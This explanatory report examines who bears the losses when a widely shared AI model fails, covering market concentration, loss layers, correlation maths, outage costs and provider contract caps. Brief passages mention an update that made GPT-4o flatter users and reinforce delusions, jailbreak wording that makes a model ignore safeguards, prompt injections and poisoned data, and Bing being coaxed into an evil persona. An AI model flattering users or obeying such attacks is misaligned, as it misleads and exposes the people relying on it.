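# Who pays when many firms fail at once because they depend on the same AI model

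## How one AI model can cause losses at many firms, and what it means to absorb them

Most companies that use artificial intelligence rent it. A few developers train foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that write text, produce code and carry out tasks on a computer, and thousands of other firms pay to use them in their own work. A fault in one model can therefore reach a bank, a hospital group and a parcel company on the same morning, even if they have nothing else in common. A shared-model failure is a single fault, attack, outage or withdrawal of a model that harms many of the firms using it at the same time.

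The task is to decide, before a shared AI model fails, who will bear the losses. Without a plan, they will fall according to contract wording, bankruptcy court rulings and hurried legislation. Terrorism insurance offers a precedent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an industry report on insuring AI, describes how that market collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The collapse froze large construction projects and grounded airlines until governments improvised a remedy.

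### From provider to customer

A provider is a company that builds a foundation model and sells access to it. A deployer is a firm that uses the model in its own work or products, and its customers are the last link in the chain. Other companies often come between the provider and the deployer. Large firms commonly buy access through the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, as Marshall (2026) notes in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Many smaller firms instead buy ordinary software from a vendor that has built a model into it, which makes the vendor a deployer too. A dental clinic with an automated booking line may not know which model handles its patients' calls.

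In principle, the cost of a loss should pass back up this chain, from the clinic to the vendor to the provider. It usually doesn't get far, because suppliers cap their liability by contract and leave the rest to deployers and then consumers, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Three providers at the top of the chain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Newer figures suggest the market is even more concentrated. In Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), published in November, Anthropic receives 55% of enterprise spending on direct programmatic access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The three providers' combined share rose from 88% to 95% in a year, and the top two's share rose from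 67% to 86%.

Menlo Ventures' ranking deserves some suspicion because the firm is an investor in Anthropic and its survey covered nearly 400 decision-makers, all of them American. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, had earlier polled 100 executives at very large companies and found OpenAI in front, with about 56% of spending on models. Those executives expected the 2026 shares to be 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. In each survey, the company that the investor had backed came first. But the same three companies have roughly nine-tenths of the market in both, and that matters more than their order for the design of a loss-sharing scheme.

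*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks payments by US businesses that use the corporate-card company Ramp, though spending is only a proxy for dependence. In October 2026, 56.8% of them paid for some AI product, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. The last two figures add up to 28.6 points more than the first, so at least 28.6% of the businesses, about half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both companies.

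Trout and colleagues count the live backups that most application developers keep with another provider as a mitigating factor, but a firm that pays two providers can't necessarily swap one for the other. Rojas (2026) argues in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that switching quickly gets expensive once an engineering team has built its review process, tests and internal tools around one model. Firms may soon make switching harder. In the August 2026 survey that Marshall describes, 26% of 169 firms expected to rely on a model provider by the end of the year for the layer that coordinates their AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). That number is rough because the respondents selected themselves.

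Open models, which anyone can download and run, account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage, according to Menlo Ventures. A firm that runs its own copy doesn't lose access if the developer has an outage or withdraws the model, but it shares any hidden flaws in the model with everyone else who downloaded it.

### Five kinds of shared-model failure

- An outage. A regional fault at the cloud company that hosts a model stops the order desks of thousands of retailers until evening.
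- A faulty update. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions.
- An exploited weakness. An attacker finds a form of words that makes a model ignore its safeguards, and uses it to pull customer records out of every firm whose assistants run on that model.
- A hidden error that creates legal claims over years. A model that helps employers screen job applications marks older candidates down slightly, and the lawsuits arrive over the following decade.
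- A withdrawal, by the provider or by a government. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut down its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

The withdrawal was short. The department lifted its controls and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It was also a mild test, because Anthropic had released the two models only days before the order and few firms can have come to rely on them. The same order would have been a harder test if it had covered a model that payroll and claims departments had been using for a year.

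Attacks that exploit a weakness in a shared model are so far mostly hypothetical. The closest real case in Trout and colleagues' report is a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce, but that flaw was in the application rather than the underlying model. Security researchers, not criminals, found most of the recorded weaknesses.

Backups help with some of these five more than others. A deployer notices an outage within minutes and a withdrawal at once, and can switch if it has an alternative. A hidden error gives no such signal, because an agent can appear to work normally while it produces plausible wrong answers. Trout and colleagues are somewhat reassured that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives a latent fault less time to build up losses than toxic chemicals had over decades. They are right about future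 harm, but job applicants whom the old version has already turned away still have claims after the fault is fixed.

A second provider does not protect a firm against everything. Some attacks work on nearly all current models, and a single appeal-court ruling could raise every deployer's liability on the same day, whichever model they use.

### On whom a loss can fall

If a parcel company's routing model fails for three days, its owners lose profit and its workers lose shifts, and perhaps jobs. If the losses are large enough, its creditors (the bank, the landlord, the fuel supplier) get back less than they are owed. Its customers get late parcels and may later pay higher prices. The model's provider may owe a refund or damages, up to the limit in its contract. The company's insurers pay if a policy applies, and reinsurers, who sell insurance to insurers, pay part of that. Taxpayers bear some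 of the loss through emergency aid, unemployment benefits and the tax the company no longer owes.

Only these eight groups can bear the losses. An industry fund gets its money from deployers or providers, and so from their owners, workers and customers. A government levy works the same way. A scheme for absorbing losses therefore cannot make them disappear, but it can shift them from some of these people to others, and it can change when people pay by collecting premiums before the event or repayments after it.

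Shifting a loss from one party to another can still change its size. If a sound firm goes bankrupt because it lacks the money to get through a few weeks, its staff leave and its contracts lapse, which adds to the damage from the original failure. Good arrangements for shifting losses prevent some of this damage, while bad ones increase the total by making firms careless.

### The vocabulary, on a loss of $10m

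Suppose that a shared-model failure costs a group of deployers $10m between them. The example is invented, and far too small to be realistic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. They have agreed in advance to split the loss like this:

| Slice of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 to $1m | The deployers themselves | $1m |
| $1m to $4m | Their insurers | $3m |
| $4m to $6m | Reinsurers | $2m |
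| $6m to $8m | A pool | $2m |
| $8m to $10m | The state | $2m |

Each row is a layer, which is one payer's slice of the total loss between a lower and an upper amount. The deployers' $1m is their retention, the part that a firm or insurer must bear before anyone else pays. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy. Capacity is the amount of loss that a payer or market is able and willing to cover, so the reinsurers here provide $2m of capacity.

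Members of a pool jointly fund one another's losses. They can pay in beforehand or promise a retrospective premium, which they owe only after a loss. The state's layer is a government backstop, a legal commitment to pay part of the losses above a stated amount, here $8m. If the law also provides for recoupment, the state later recovers its $2m through a levy, perhaps on insurance policies.

Who pays depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were $3m, the deployers would pay $1m, their insurers would pay $2m, and the other three would pay nothing. If it were $12m, the top $2m would be above every layer and fall back on the deployers, who would then pay $3m in total.

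The insurers could also get this cover from investors instead of reinsurers. With a catastrophe bond, investors hand over $2m at the start, earn interest on it, and lose the principal if a defined disaster occurs, which frees the money to pay claims. Payment depends on the trigger, the condition that must be met before a policy, bond, pool or backstop pays. If the trigger is an outage of more than twelve hours, the bond pays nothing for an eleven-hour outage that costs the full $10m, but pays in full for a thirteen-hour outage that does little damage over a quiet holiday weekend. This is basis risk, the risk that a payment set by an index differs from the actual loss.

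Sometimes nobody can be sure before a loss whether an insurer's layer exists, because the policy's wording neither includes nor excludes AI. Cover that a policy may give in this way is called silent cover. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that this is hard to sort out because the AI in a given loss might be the cause, the tool, the product that failed, or just part of the background, and a different policy may apply in each case.

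The deployers bear the first $1m of losses to limit moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will pay. A deployer that knows a pool will cover every hour of an outage has little reason to pay for a backup model.

The upper layers exist because these losses can arrive together. Suppose 10,000 deployers (again invented) each have a 1% chance of making a claim in any year. If the claims are unrelated, an insurer can expect about 100 a year, and in nineteen years out of twenty the number will be between roughly 80 and 120. Now suppose the 1% is instead the chance of a common shock, a single cause that produces losses at many firms at once, here at all 10,000. The average is still 100 claims a year, but in a typical century ninety-nine years bring no claims and one brings 10,000, which would take a hundred years' worth of premiums to cover. Insuring another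 10,000 deployers would make unrelated claims more predictable, but it would double the bill from a common shock.

When many firms depend on the same AI model, its failure can cause them all to lose money at once, and insurers can't average out such correlated losses by adding more policyholders. A real failure would not affect every firm equally, since some would have backups and others would barely notice. Leung and colleagues list independence of losses among six conditions for insurability, and they identify dependence on a few foundation models as the only truly new problem that AI brings to insurers. CSIS compares this risk to terrorism or a pandemic more than to ordinary accidents.

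### Short of cash, or insolvent

After a failure, a firm can face two kinds of trouble, and the remedy for one does not help with the other, as two more invented examples show.

Firm A owns $8m in assets, nearly all of it premises, vans and unpaid customer invoices, and owes $5m. An outage stops it from sending invoices for two weeks, and on Friday it has $200,000 in the bank and a $500,000 payroll due. It is illiquid, meaning short of cash, but still worth about $3m. A $300,000 loan gets it through the week, and it repays the loan once the invoices go out.

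Firm B owns $6m in assets, including $2m in cash, and owes $5m. It then discovers that a hidden error in the AI model it uses has left it owing another $3m in claims. It can still meet Friday's payroll, but it is insolvent because it owes $8m and owns $6m. A $2m loan would leave it with $8m in assets and $10m in debts, so the gap would still be $2m. The gap closes only if someone gives Firm B money it doesn't have to repay, or if its creditors accept $2m less than it owes them.

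Outages mostly produce firms like A, and hidden errors produce firms like B. But Firm A may end up insolvent too if it cannot find a loan and has to sell its vans by Friday for whatever they fetch. A shared-model failure makes that more likely, since thousands of firms would be asking the same banks for money in the same week. This is the usual argument for a lender of last resort, a public body (typically a central bank) that lends in a crisis when private lenders will not. Such a lender would have to tell the two firms apart quickly, but if the claims against Firm B take years to surface, anyone who compares the accounts that Friday will probably think B is the safer borrower.

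## Estimating how large a simultaneous loss could be

Anyone designing a plan for sharing losses needs to know the cost of both an average year and a very bad year, because the first figure is a poor guide to the second.

### Ten thousand invented firms

In the earlier example, 10,000 hypothetical deployers each have a 1% yearly chance of a loss. If every loss is $10m, the expected 100 losses a year cost $1bn.

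If the losses are independent, the number of firms hit has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of about ten. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year, a level of loss that has only a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a given year. Here, that level is about 126 losses, which cost $1.26bn.

Now suppose that in one year out of 100, on average, a shared-model failure hits 3,000 of the firms and costs $30bn. To keep the comparison fair, each firm's yearly chance of a loss should stay at 1%, so other losses must become rarer. In a year without a shared failure, about 71 firms lose money instead of 100. A typical century then has 3,000 losses in the one bad year and 7,000 in the other ninety-nine, the same total of 10,000 as before. The expected loss is still $1bn a year, and no firm could detect the change from its own risk. But the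 1-in-200 year now costs $30bn, about 24 times as much as before.

A standard formula connects the two cases:

Variance of the number of firms hit = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

N is the number of firms, p is each firm's chance of a loss, and r is the correlation between the losses of any two firms, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. When r is 0, the variance in the number of firms with losses is 99, so the standard deviation is about ten. With the shared failure, the variance is about 85,000, which corresponds to an r of about 0.086. Nearly all of that variance comes from the difference between an ordinary year, when 71 firms have losses, and the bad year, when 3,000 do.

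That is a weak correlation by most standards. If one firm has a loss, the chance that any other given firm has one in the same year rises from 1% to about 9.5%. The correlation has such a large effect because the formula multiplies it by 9,999. Even an r of 0.001 would more than triple the standard deviation. With r at 0.086, the standard deviation never falls below 2.9 times the average, however many firms join.

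The correlation r alone does not determine how bad the worst years are. Suppose the shared failure hits all 10,000 firms, but only once in about 1,150 years. The correlation is again 0.086, yet the 1-in-200 year costs less than $1.2bn because the failure is too rare to affect it. Past claims are also an unreliable way to estimate r. In the earlier example, ten years of claims would have a 90% chance of containing no shared failure, and an analyst who relied on them would then conclude that the losses were independent.

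### What the bad year does to the premium

An insurer that covers all 10,000 firms needs $30bn on hand for the bad year. Part of this is the premium it collects, P, and investors have to supply the rest. If they want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium must cover the average loss plus their return. In billions of dollars:

P = 1 + 0.08(30 − P)

This gives a P of about $3.15bn, or $315,000 a year from each firm, against an average loss of $100,000. If the losses were independent and the insurer needed only $1.26bn on hand, each firm would pay about $102,000. This calculation leaves out the insurer's running costs and assumes that investors will put up nearly $27bn.

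The premium depends much more on the size of the shared failure than on how often it happens. If the failure came once in 50 years instead of once in 100, with other losses unchanged, the premium would rise by about 9%, to $3.43bn. If it still came once in 100 years but cost $60bn, the premium would rise by about 79%, to $5.65bn. Investors might want more than 8% for a more frequent disaster, which would narrow the difference. Analysts can at least begin to estimate the size of a shared failure, but they have hardly any record from which to estimate its frequency.

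### Putting in real numbers

The 3,000 firms in the example could come from a calculation like this one, whose percentages are also invented:

10,000 deployers × 50% that use the failed model × 60% of those with no working backup = 3,000 firms

For an outage, the $10m per firm could come from another:

$1m of income a day × 50% that depends on the model × 20 days = $10m

Twenty days is a very long outage. For lost income alone to reach $30bn, the hypothetical failure would have to last much longer than any recent outage at the big cloud providers, or hit much larger firms.

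**Share of deployers on each model.** Available figures don't measure this share exactly. Menlo Ventures measures spending, while Ramp counts every business that pays a provider anything, even for a few subscriptions. Neither includes firms that depend on a model through a software vendor. The relevant share also depends on the type of failure. Trout and colleagues point out that providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, so a bad update to one family affects fewer firms than an outage of the provider's whole service.

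**Length of failure.** The best data on how long outages last come from cloud services. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and insures against their outages, counted 175.3 hours of critical cloud downtime in 2025, down from 244.8 in 2024 (Jain, 2026, *Critical cloud outage risk remains significant despite decline in occurrence*). Trout and colleagues judge that model providers have not yet matched the clouds' record of short and rare outages. Losses may not grow in proportion to an outage's length. A customer who can't place an order at ten may well come back at noon, but after a week has probably gone elsewhere.

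**Dependence** is the fraction of a firm's income that stops when the model does, and it varies widely by industry. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the average loss ranged from $6m for a manufacturer to $143m for an airline.

A firm's backup has to work when other firms need theirs too. If all of Anthropic's enterprise customers moved to OpenAI at once, OpenAI's enterprise load would nearly triple, using Menlo Ventures' spending shares as a rough guide to usage. Trout and colleagues argue that today's failover arrangements mostly help individual organisations manage their load and were not designed to contain trouble across a large network of agents. A report by the analytics firm CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re also judged it impractical to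 change cloud providers during an outage, according to TechIntelPro's summary.

A hidden error causes no downtime, so its losses need a different calculation. If an employer's model screens 50,000 job applications a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them for two years, 1,000 people are affected. If one in ten brings a claim that costs $100,000 to settle, the employer loses $10m, the same as in the invented outage. But the loss doesn't belong to a single year, so the idea of a 1-in-200 year fits it badly.

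The remaining input, frequency, will have to come mostly from judgement. Those estimates may still be fairly accurate. Trout and colleagues note that insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, on very little data, and credit this partly to the insurers' own engineers and on-site inspections.

### Where a shared loss can start

The calculation above treats the shared failure as one event with one cause. Trout and colleagues list six sources of what insurers call accumulation risk, the risk that many policyholders claim at once. The last column of the table is an inference from how each source works.

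| Source | How the loss spreads | Does a backup with another model provider help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A change in the law | One ruling raises the liability of every deployer | No |
| The big clouds | An outage stops the models and applications that run there | Only if the backup runs on another cloud |
| Popular applications and tools | A bug reaches every customer of the product | Rarely |
| Foundation model providers | A flaw or withdrawal reaches everything built on the model | Yes, if the firm notices in time |
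| Weaknesses common to most models | One attack works on several providers' models | Hardly |
| Interaction between agents | Different firms' agents set off one another's errors | Unclear |

Unforeseen changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. Of the possible sources of simultaneous losses, insurers know cloud providers best, because they have modelled cloud outages for years. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. A firm's backup model may run in the same data centre as its main one.

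Among applications, Trout and colleagues worry most about agents that can move money, because these agents rely on only a handful of payment platforms. Model providers can also cause a shared loss without any flaw. Anthropic's Mythos model changed the risk for everyone's computers through its new ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software.

Attacks that work across providers include poisoned training data and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Researchers have shown that some prompt injections can spread from agent to agent without human help.

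Interaction between agents is the hardest source to put into a formula, because there may be no faulty component. Trout and colleagues compare it to a bank run or to trading algorithms that cause a sudden market crash. In a small real case they cite from early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. Bing then found the posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

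### What recent outages cost

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is the best-documented case of one supplier's mistake hitting many large firms on the same day, though it did not involve AI. The faulty update disabled about 8.5 million devices. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) combined the company's monitoring of about 6,000 technology businesses with a model of interruption costs. It found that the outage disrupted 124 of the Fortune 500 companies (excluding Microsoft), including all the airlines, and put their direct losses at $5.4bn.

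That works out at about $44m for each company hit. The proportion hit, 25%, is close to the 30% in the invented example. The loss per firm is more than four times as large, though these are giant companies. The estimate leaves out losses at firms that depend on these companies, so the full cost was higher.

Parametrix estimated that 10% to 20% of the loss was insured, or $0.54bn to $1.08bn, but it took that ratio from past studies, not from claims. Fortune (2024) reported other estimates of insured losses, $300m to $1bn from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400m to $1.5bn from CyberCube.

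The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 was much cheaper. It began when two automated systems tried to update the same data at once, according to *Actuarial Review*. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) gives a loss to US companies of $500m to $650m, over a severe phase of 2 hours and 36 minutes and a patchier one of 7.5 hours. CIR Magazine's *AWS outage* reported CyberCube's view that the outage had probably affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in total. If most of the 70,000 were American, the average loss was about $10,000, a thousandth of the loss in the invented example.

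CyberCube estimated the insured loss from the AWS outage at $38m to $581m and expected the final figure to fall towards the lower end. The range is wide partly because the outage's two phases lasted about ten hours in total, while cyber policies typically start paying for lost business only after a wait of eight to twelve hours (Zywave, *AWS Outage Could Be a Moderate Loss for Insurers and Reinsurers*, 2025). Nine days after the outage, Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a network that delivers websites and applications, failed after an accidental change to its settings.

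In 2019 Guy Carpenter and CyberCube estimated that a long outage at a major cloud provider would cause a loss of $14.3bn, according to Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019). That is almost 25 times the top of CyberCube's range for the real AWS outage, which was over within the day. Any estimate therefore depends heavily on how long the outage is assumed to last.

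For the AI providers, the evidence consists mostly of user complaints. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives counts from Downdetector, a site where users report problems. Reports about Claude rose from almost none in early 2025 to 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026. ChatGPT had the largest single spike, with about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, though its typical daily count fell by nearly half between April 2025 and April 2026. These counts rise when a service gains users as well as when it becomes less reliable, and they can't be converted into dollar losses.

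ChatGPT failed around the world again on 19 July 2026, and six days later it went down together with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recorded both outages in its monitor of AI incidents. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) describes the 19 July outage as disrupting critical digital workflows, while OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) classes the later one as causing no harm under the monitor's definitions. Neither entry estimates the cost of the lost work.

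An outage at a model provider would probably look more like the AWS case than the CrowdStrike one. Parametrix found that firms with many physical computers of their own took longest to recover from the CrowdStrike update. A model that runs on a provider's servers comes back for everyone when the provider fixes it. Parametrix also warns against relying on CrowdStrike as the main guide to cloud failures, because the two hit different industries.

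Agents make this comparison less reassuring. Jess Fung, Guy Carpenter's head of cyber analytics, has cited the idea that losses are limited because most cyber damage is reversible, and has suggested that language models may weaken that assumption. If an agent spends a morning paying the wrong invoices, restoring the service doesn't reverse the payments.

### Different providers, the same mistake

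All these outages started at one company. If models from different companies also fail together, the 50% in the calculation above is too low, and so is the 60%, because some of the backups will share the fault.

A study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, published on 23 November 2026, distinguishes two ways many firms can fail at once. With concentration, firms depend on the same provider, model or cloud, perhaps without knowing it. With correlation, separate systems fail in the same way because their makers used similar data, assumptions or designs. For example, two banks with unrelated AI products could turn down the same good borrowers without either having an outage.

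The study identifies risks through interviews with 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives, held between July and September 2026. The researchers did not try to measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes how the team sorted AI risks into four zones. The first is limited losses that existing insurance could in principle cover, the second is failures with a clear cause that hit many firms, the third is errors where liability is unclear, and the fourth is systemic risks whose scale can hardly be known in advance. The $30bn failure in the invented example belongs in the second zone. The formulas above work there, but much less well in the last two zones, where nobody can fill in the inputs.

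*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, measured shared mistakes directly by comparing the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

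Kim and colleagues' result weakens the case for diversifying by buying the two best models on the market. It doesn't supply the r in the formula, because r is the correlation between firms' losses and the study measured the correlation between models' test answers. Two models can misread the same contract clause, but only one firm may lose money because the other firm's lawyer catches the mistake. Newer models may also behave differently from those in the study.

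### Does AI add a new single point of failure?

Guy Carpenter has made the best-known case that a year with $30bn in losses is not yet a serious prospect. At a meeting of actuaries in Toronto in 2025, its staff argued that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that catastrophe models are meant to capture, meaning a shared technology whose failure disrupts many companies. They expected AI to make ordinary cyberattacks more frequent and more severe instead. The makers of two leading cyber catastrophe models, CyberCube and Cyence, told them that AI's footprint was not broad enough, or its effect on firms' revenue not large enough, for it to qualify as a single point of failure. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports the argument in full.

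The broker had taken a different view the year before, when Guy Carpenter (2024) wrote that an AI vendor becomes a single point of failure for all the customers who use its models. By March 2026 its position was between those of the two earlier reports. Guy Carpenter's *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification* (2026) accepts that AI may create new single points of failure, but argues that firms still use it mainly to stand out from competitors, gain insight and save effort, so an interruption does not necessarily cause a major loss for cyber insurers.

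The argument that AI providers have too few customers to cause a large simultaneous loss is now much weaker. In October 2026, nearly half of the American businesses in Ramp's data were paying Anthropic. An outage can also cause large losses without affecting a large share of firms. By Guy Carpenter's own estimate, the CrowdStrike outage affected fewer than 1% of companies worldwide with cyber insurance, and it still cost the Fortune 500 $5.4bn.

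The argument about revenue is stronger. Claude and ChatGPT have failed repeatedly, in front of hundreds of millions of users, and public accounts of those outages describe annoyance more than financial damage. But Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks* reports that CyberCube said in April 2026 that modellers would increasingly need to treat AI providers as shared points of failure if AI moves from helping with work to running core operations. So the two sides disagree less about how a shared loss would happen than about how much work firms have already handed over that they can't do without the model. A survey could measure this by asking firms which activities would stop on the first day without their main model, and which after a week.

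Guy Carpenter's objection also concerns only interruption and cyber policies, which leaves out the employer with the biased screening model. Its competitor Gallagher Re starts with that kind of loss. According to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the firm argues that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across many industries and countries at once, and that existing methods struggle to model them. All these brokers and modellers earn money from selling reinsurance or risk models, so none is a neutral judge of how worried insurers should be. But a broker has little to gain from playing down a risk, which makes Guy Carpenter's scepticism slightly more persuasive.

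### What nobody has estimated

As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues found nobody systematically tracking what percentage of deployed agents rely on the same three model providers, the same clouds or the same outside tools and data sources. Without that figure, the 50% in the calculation above remains a guess. They also found nobody systematically tracking which firms' agents deal with which others, or how much traffic passes between them.

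They want modelling firms and regulators to write formal scenarios that define the event precisely, estimate the largest probable loss and the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 year loss, and describe how the loss spreads. Lloyd's of London and Cambridge researchers have done this for cyberattacks, and CyberCube has made a start on AI. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* finds that AI risk overlaps with cyber risk but that much of it is fundamentally new, and it proposes a separate framework that reaches well beyond cyber policies.

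No estimate yet combines all the parts. The outage figures cover single past events, the Zurich and St. Gallen study gives no figures for losses, and the tests of shared mistakes measure wrong answers but not the financial losses they cause firms. Three quantities are especially hard to find: the chance that a leading model is unavailable for more than a week, the number of backups that would still work if everyone switched at once, and the number of people who would sue over an error shared by several models.

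Governments could speed this up. Each year the US Federal Insurance Office gives insurers that cover terrorism a hypothetical attack and asks them to estimate their losses. Trout and colleagues suggest that it choose an attack that involves AI. Insurers would then have to find out which AI models their policyholders use. The exercise would still leave out faulty updates and government orders to withdraw a model, because neither is terrorism.

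## Finding who pays under today's contracts and insurance policies

When a shared model fails, each firm's share of the loss depends mostly on the contract it signed for the model and the insurance policies it already had. A lawyer would read the contract first.

One of the 10,000 invented firms is a small staffing agency that pays a provider $60,000 a year for a model that screens job applications for its clients. The model has the hidden error from the earlier example, and the agency owes $10m to 100 wrongly rejected applicants. Before the claims, the agency's assets exceeded its debts by $3m.

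### What the provider owes

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit its liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement sets the limit at "the total amount customer paid to OpenAI during the twelve months" before the event. ConductAtlas, an archive of online terms, reports the same cap in a version dated 1 January 2026. The agency can therefore recover at most the $60,000 it paid in the previous 12 months, or 0.6% of its $10m loss.

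Even the $60,000 is doubtful, because both contracts also exclude lost profits. Anthropic's exclusion also covers lost revenue, lost data and the cost of buying a substitute. Another invented firm, an online retailer, loses $10m of income in a twenty-day outage. Under Anthropic's terms it can't claim that income or the cost of moving to another model, so it can claim little beyond the fees it paid for a service it didn't receive. The agency's loss is money it owes to others, but Anthropic could argue that this is also an excluded consequential loss.

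A withdrawal is worse for the customer. Anthropic may suspend access if the law prohibits the service, the service is under attack, or a supplier cuts Anthropic off, and it accepts no liability for customers' resulting losses. An order like the one that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fits the first case.

OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a customer that could prove either might recover more. It would have to do so in private arbitration, which both OpenAI and Anthropic require. Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. If one failure hurt 3,000 of them, each would have to bring its own case over perhaps $60,000, and legal fees could easily exceed that. If all 3,000 won the maximum, the provider would pay $180m towards a $30bn loss.

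The caps are harsh on customers but hard to avoid at current prices. In the invented example, a shared failure that costs $30bn once in 100 years costs an average of $300m a year. If the provider of the failed model accepted full liability, it would have to charge each of its 5,000 customers, half of the 10,000 firms, another $60,000 a year just to cover that average. This would double the agency's bill. The provider would also have to pay investors to keep $30bn ready. CSIS reports that even large deployers routinely accept terms from AI providers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because there are so few providers.

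### What the copyright indemnities cover

Both companies exempt one promise from the cap. If someone sues a customer, claiming that the service or its output infringes their intellectual property, the provider will defend the customer and pay any judgment. Anthropic's indemnity also covers claims over the data it used to train its models.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's indemnities have wide exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, withdraw the indemnity for outputs if the customer ignored the safety or citation features, modified the output, or used it together with products that OpenAI did not supply. Anthropic has a similar exception for combinations. Nearly every deployer combines a model with something else, so coverage depends heavily on how strictly an arbitrator reads these clauses. Neither indemnity covers trademark claims over the use of an output in trade,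 and OpenAI gives none for test versions of its products.

The indemnities don't help the agency, because its claims are about discrimination. CSIS lists other losses that remain under the cap, including wrongful death, defamation, fraud and regulatory penalties. The indemnities do shift one kind of shared loss back to the provider. If a court found that a popular model infringed copyright, thousands of customers could face claims, and the provider would owe them all a defence at once, with no upper limit.

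In return, OpenAI's agreement requires customers to cover its costs when a third party brings a claim related to an application they built with its models. If a rejected applicant sued OpenAI instead of the agency, OpenAI could require the agency to cover those costs, and the cap would not apply. OpenAI's current terms for its agents also make users responsible for the agents' actions, including payments.

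### What the older insurance policies might pay

The agency's lawyer next checks its insurance. Many firms hold several of the policies below, and each policy covers a different kind of loss. The last two columns are inferences from each policy's usual scope, and the actual wording of a policy could change any entry.

| Policy | What it is for | The agency's discrimination claims | The retailer's lost income |
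| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General liability | Injury to other people, damage to their property, and harms such as defamation | Unlikely | No |
| Cyber | Data breaches, network interruptions and privacy claims | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| Technology errors and omissions | Clients' losses when technology the firm supplies fails | Only if the agency sells the screening as a technology service | No |
| Professional liability | Mistakes in the firm's professional work | The best chance | No |
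| Employment practices | Discrimination and similar claims by workers and applicants | Perhaps, if it covers applicants to the agency's clients | No |

The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow warns that cyber policies mainly cover breaches and interruptions, which leaves out biased decisions and bad automated advice. The retailer has a stronger claim, but only if its policy extends to outages at suppliers, counts the model provider as a supplier, and covers accidents as well as attacks. Even an attack can be hard to classify. Leung and colleagues ask whether tricking a model with a malicious prompt counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System", and a cyber claim can depend on wording like this.

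General liability policies raise a similar problem. They generally pay for an "occurrence", roughly an accident, and according to SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, courts will probably have to settle whether harm from AI counts as one.

Most of these policies don't mention AI, so any protection they give for AI losses is silent cover. CSIS cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, and no insurer has charged for it. The omission can help the policyholder, because courts often interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. But a dispute over wording can take years, and the agency has to respond to 100 claims in the meantime.

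Insurers faced a similar problem with computer attacks, when policies written for fires and lawsuits turned out to cover cyber losses that nobody had priced. In July 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow, Lloyd's of London ordered its insurers to state in every policy whether it covers cyber losses. Trout and colleagues want regulators and Lloyd's to set a deadline for doing the same with AI losses.

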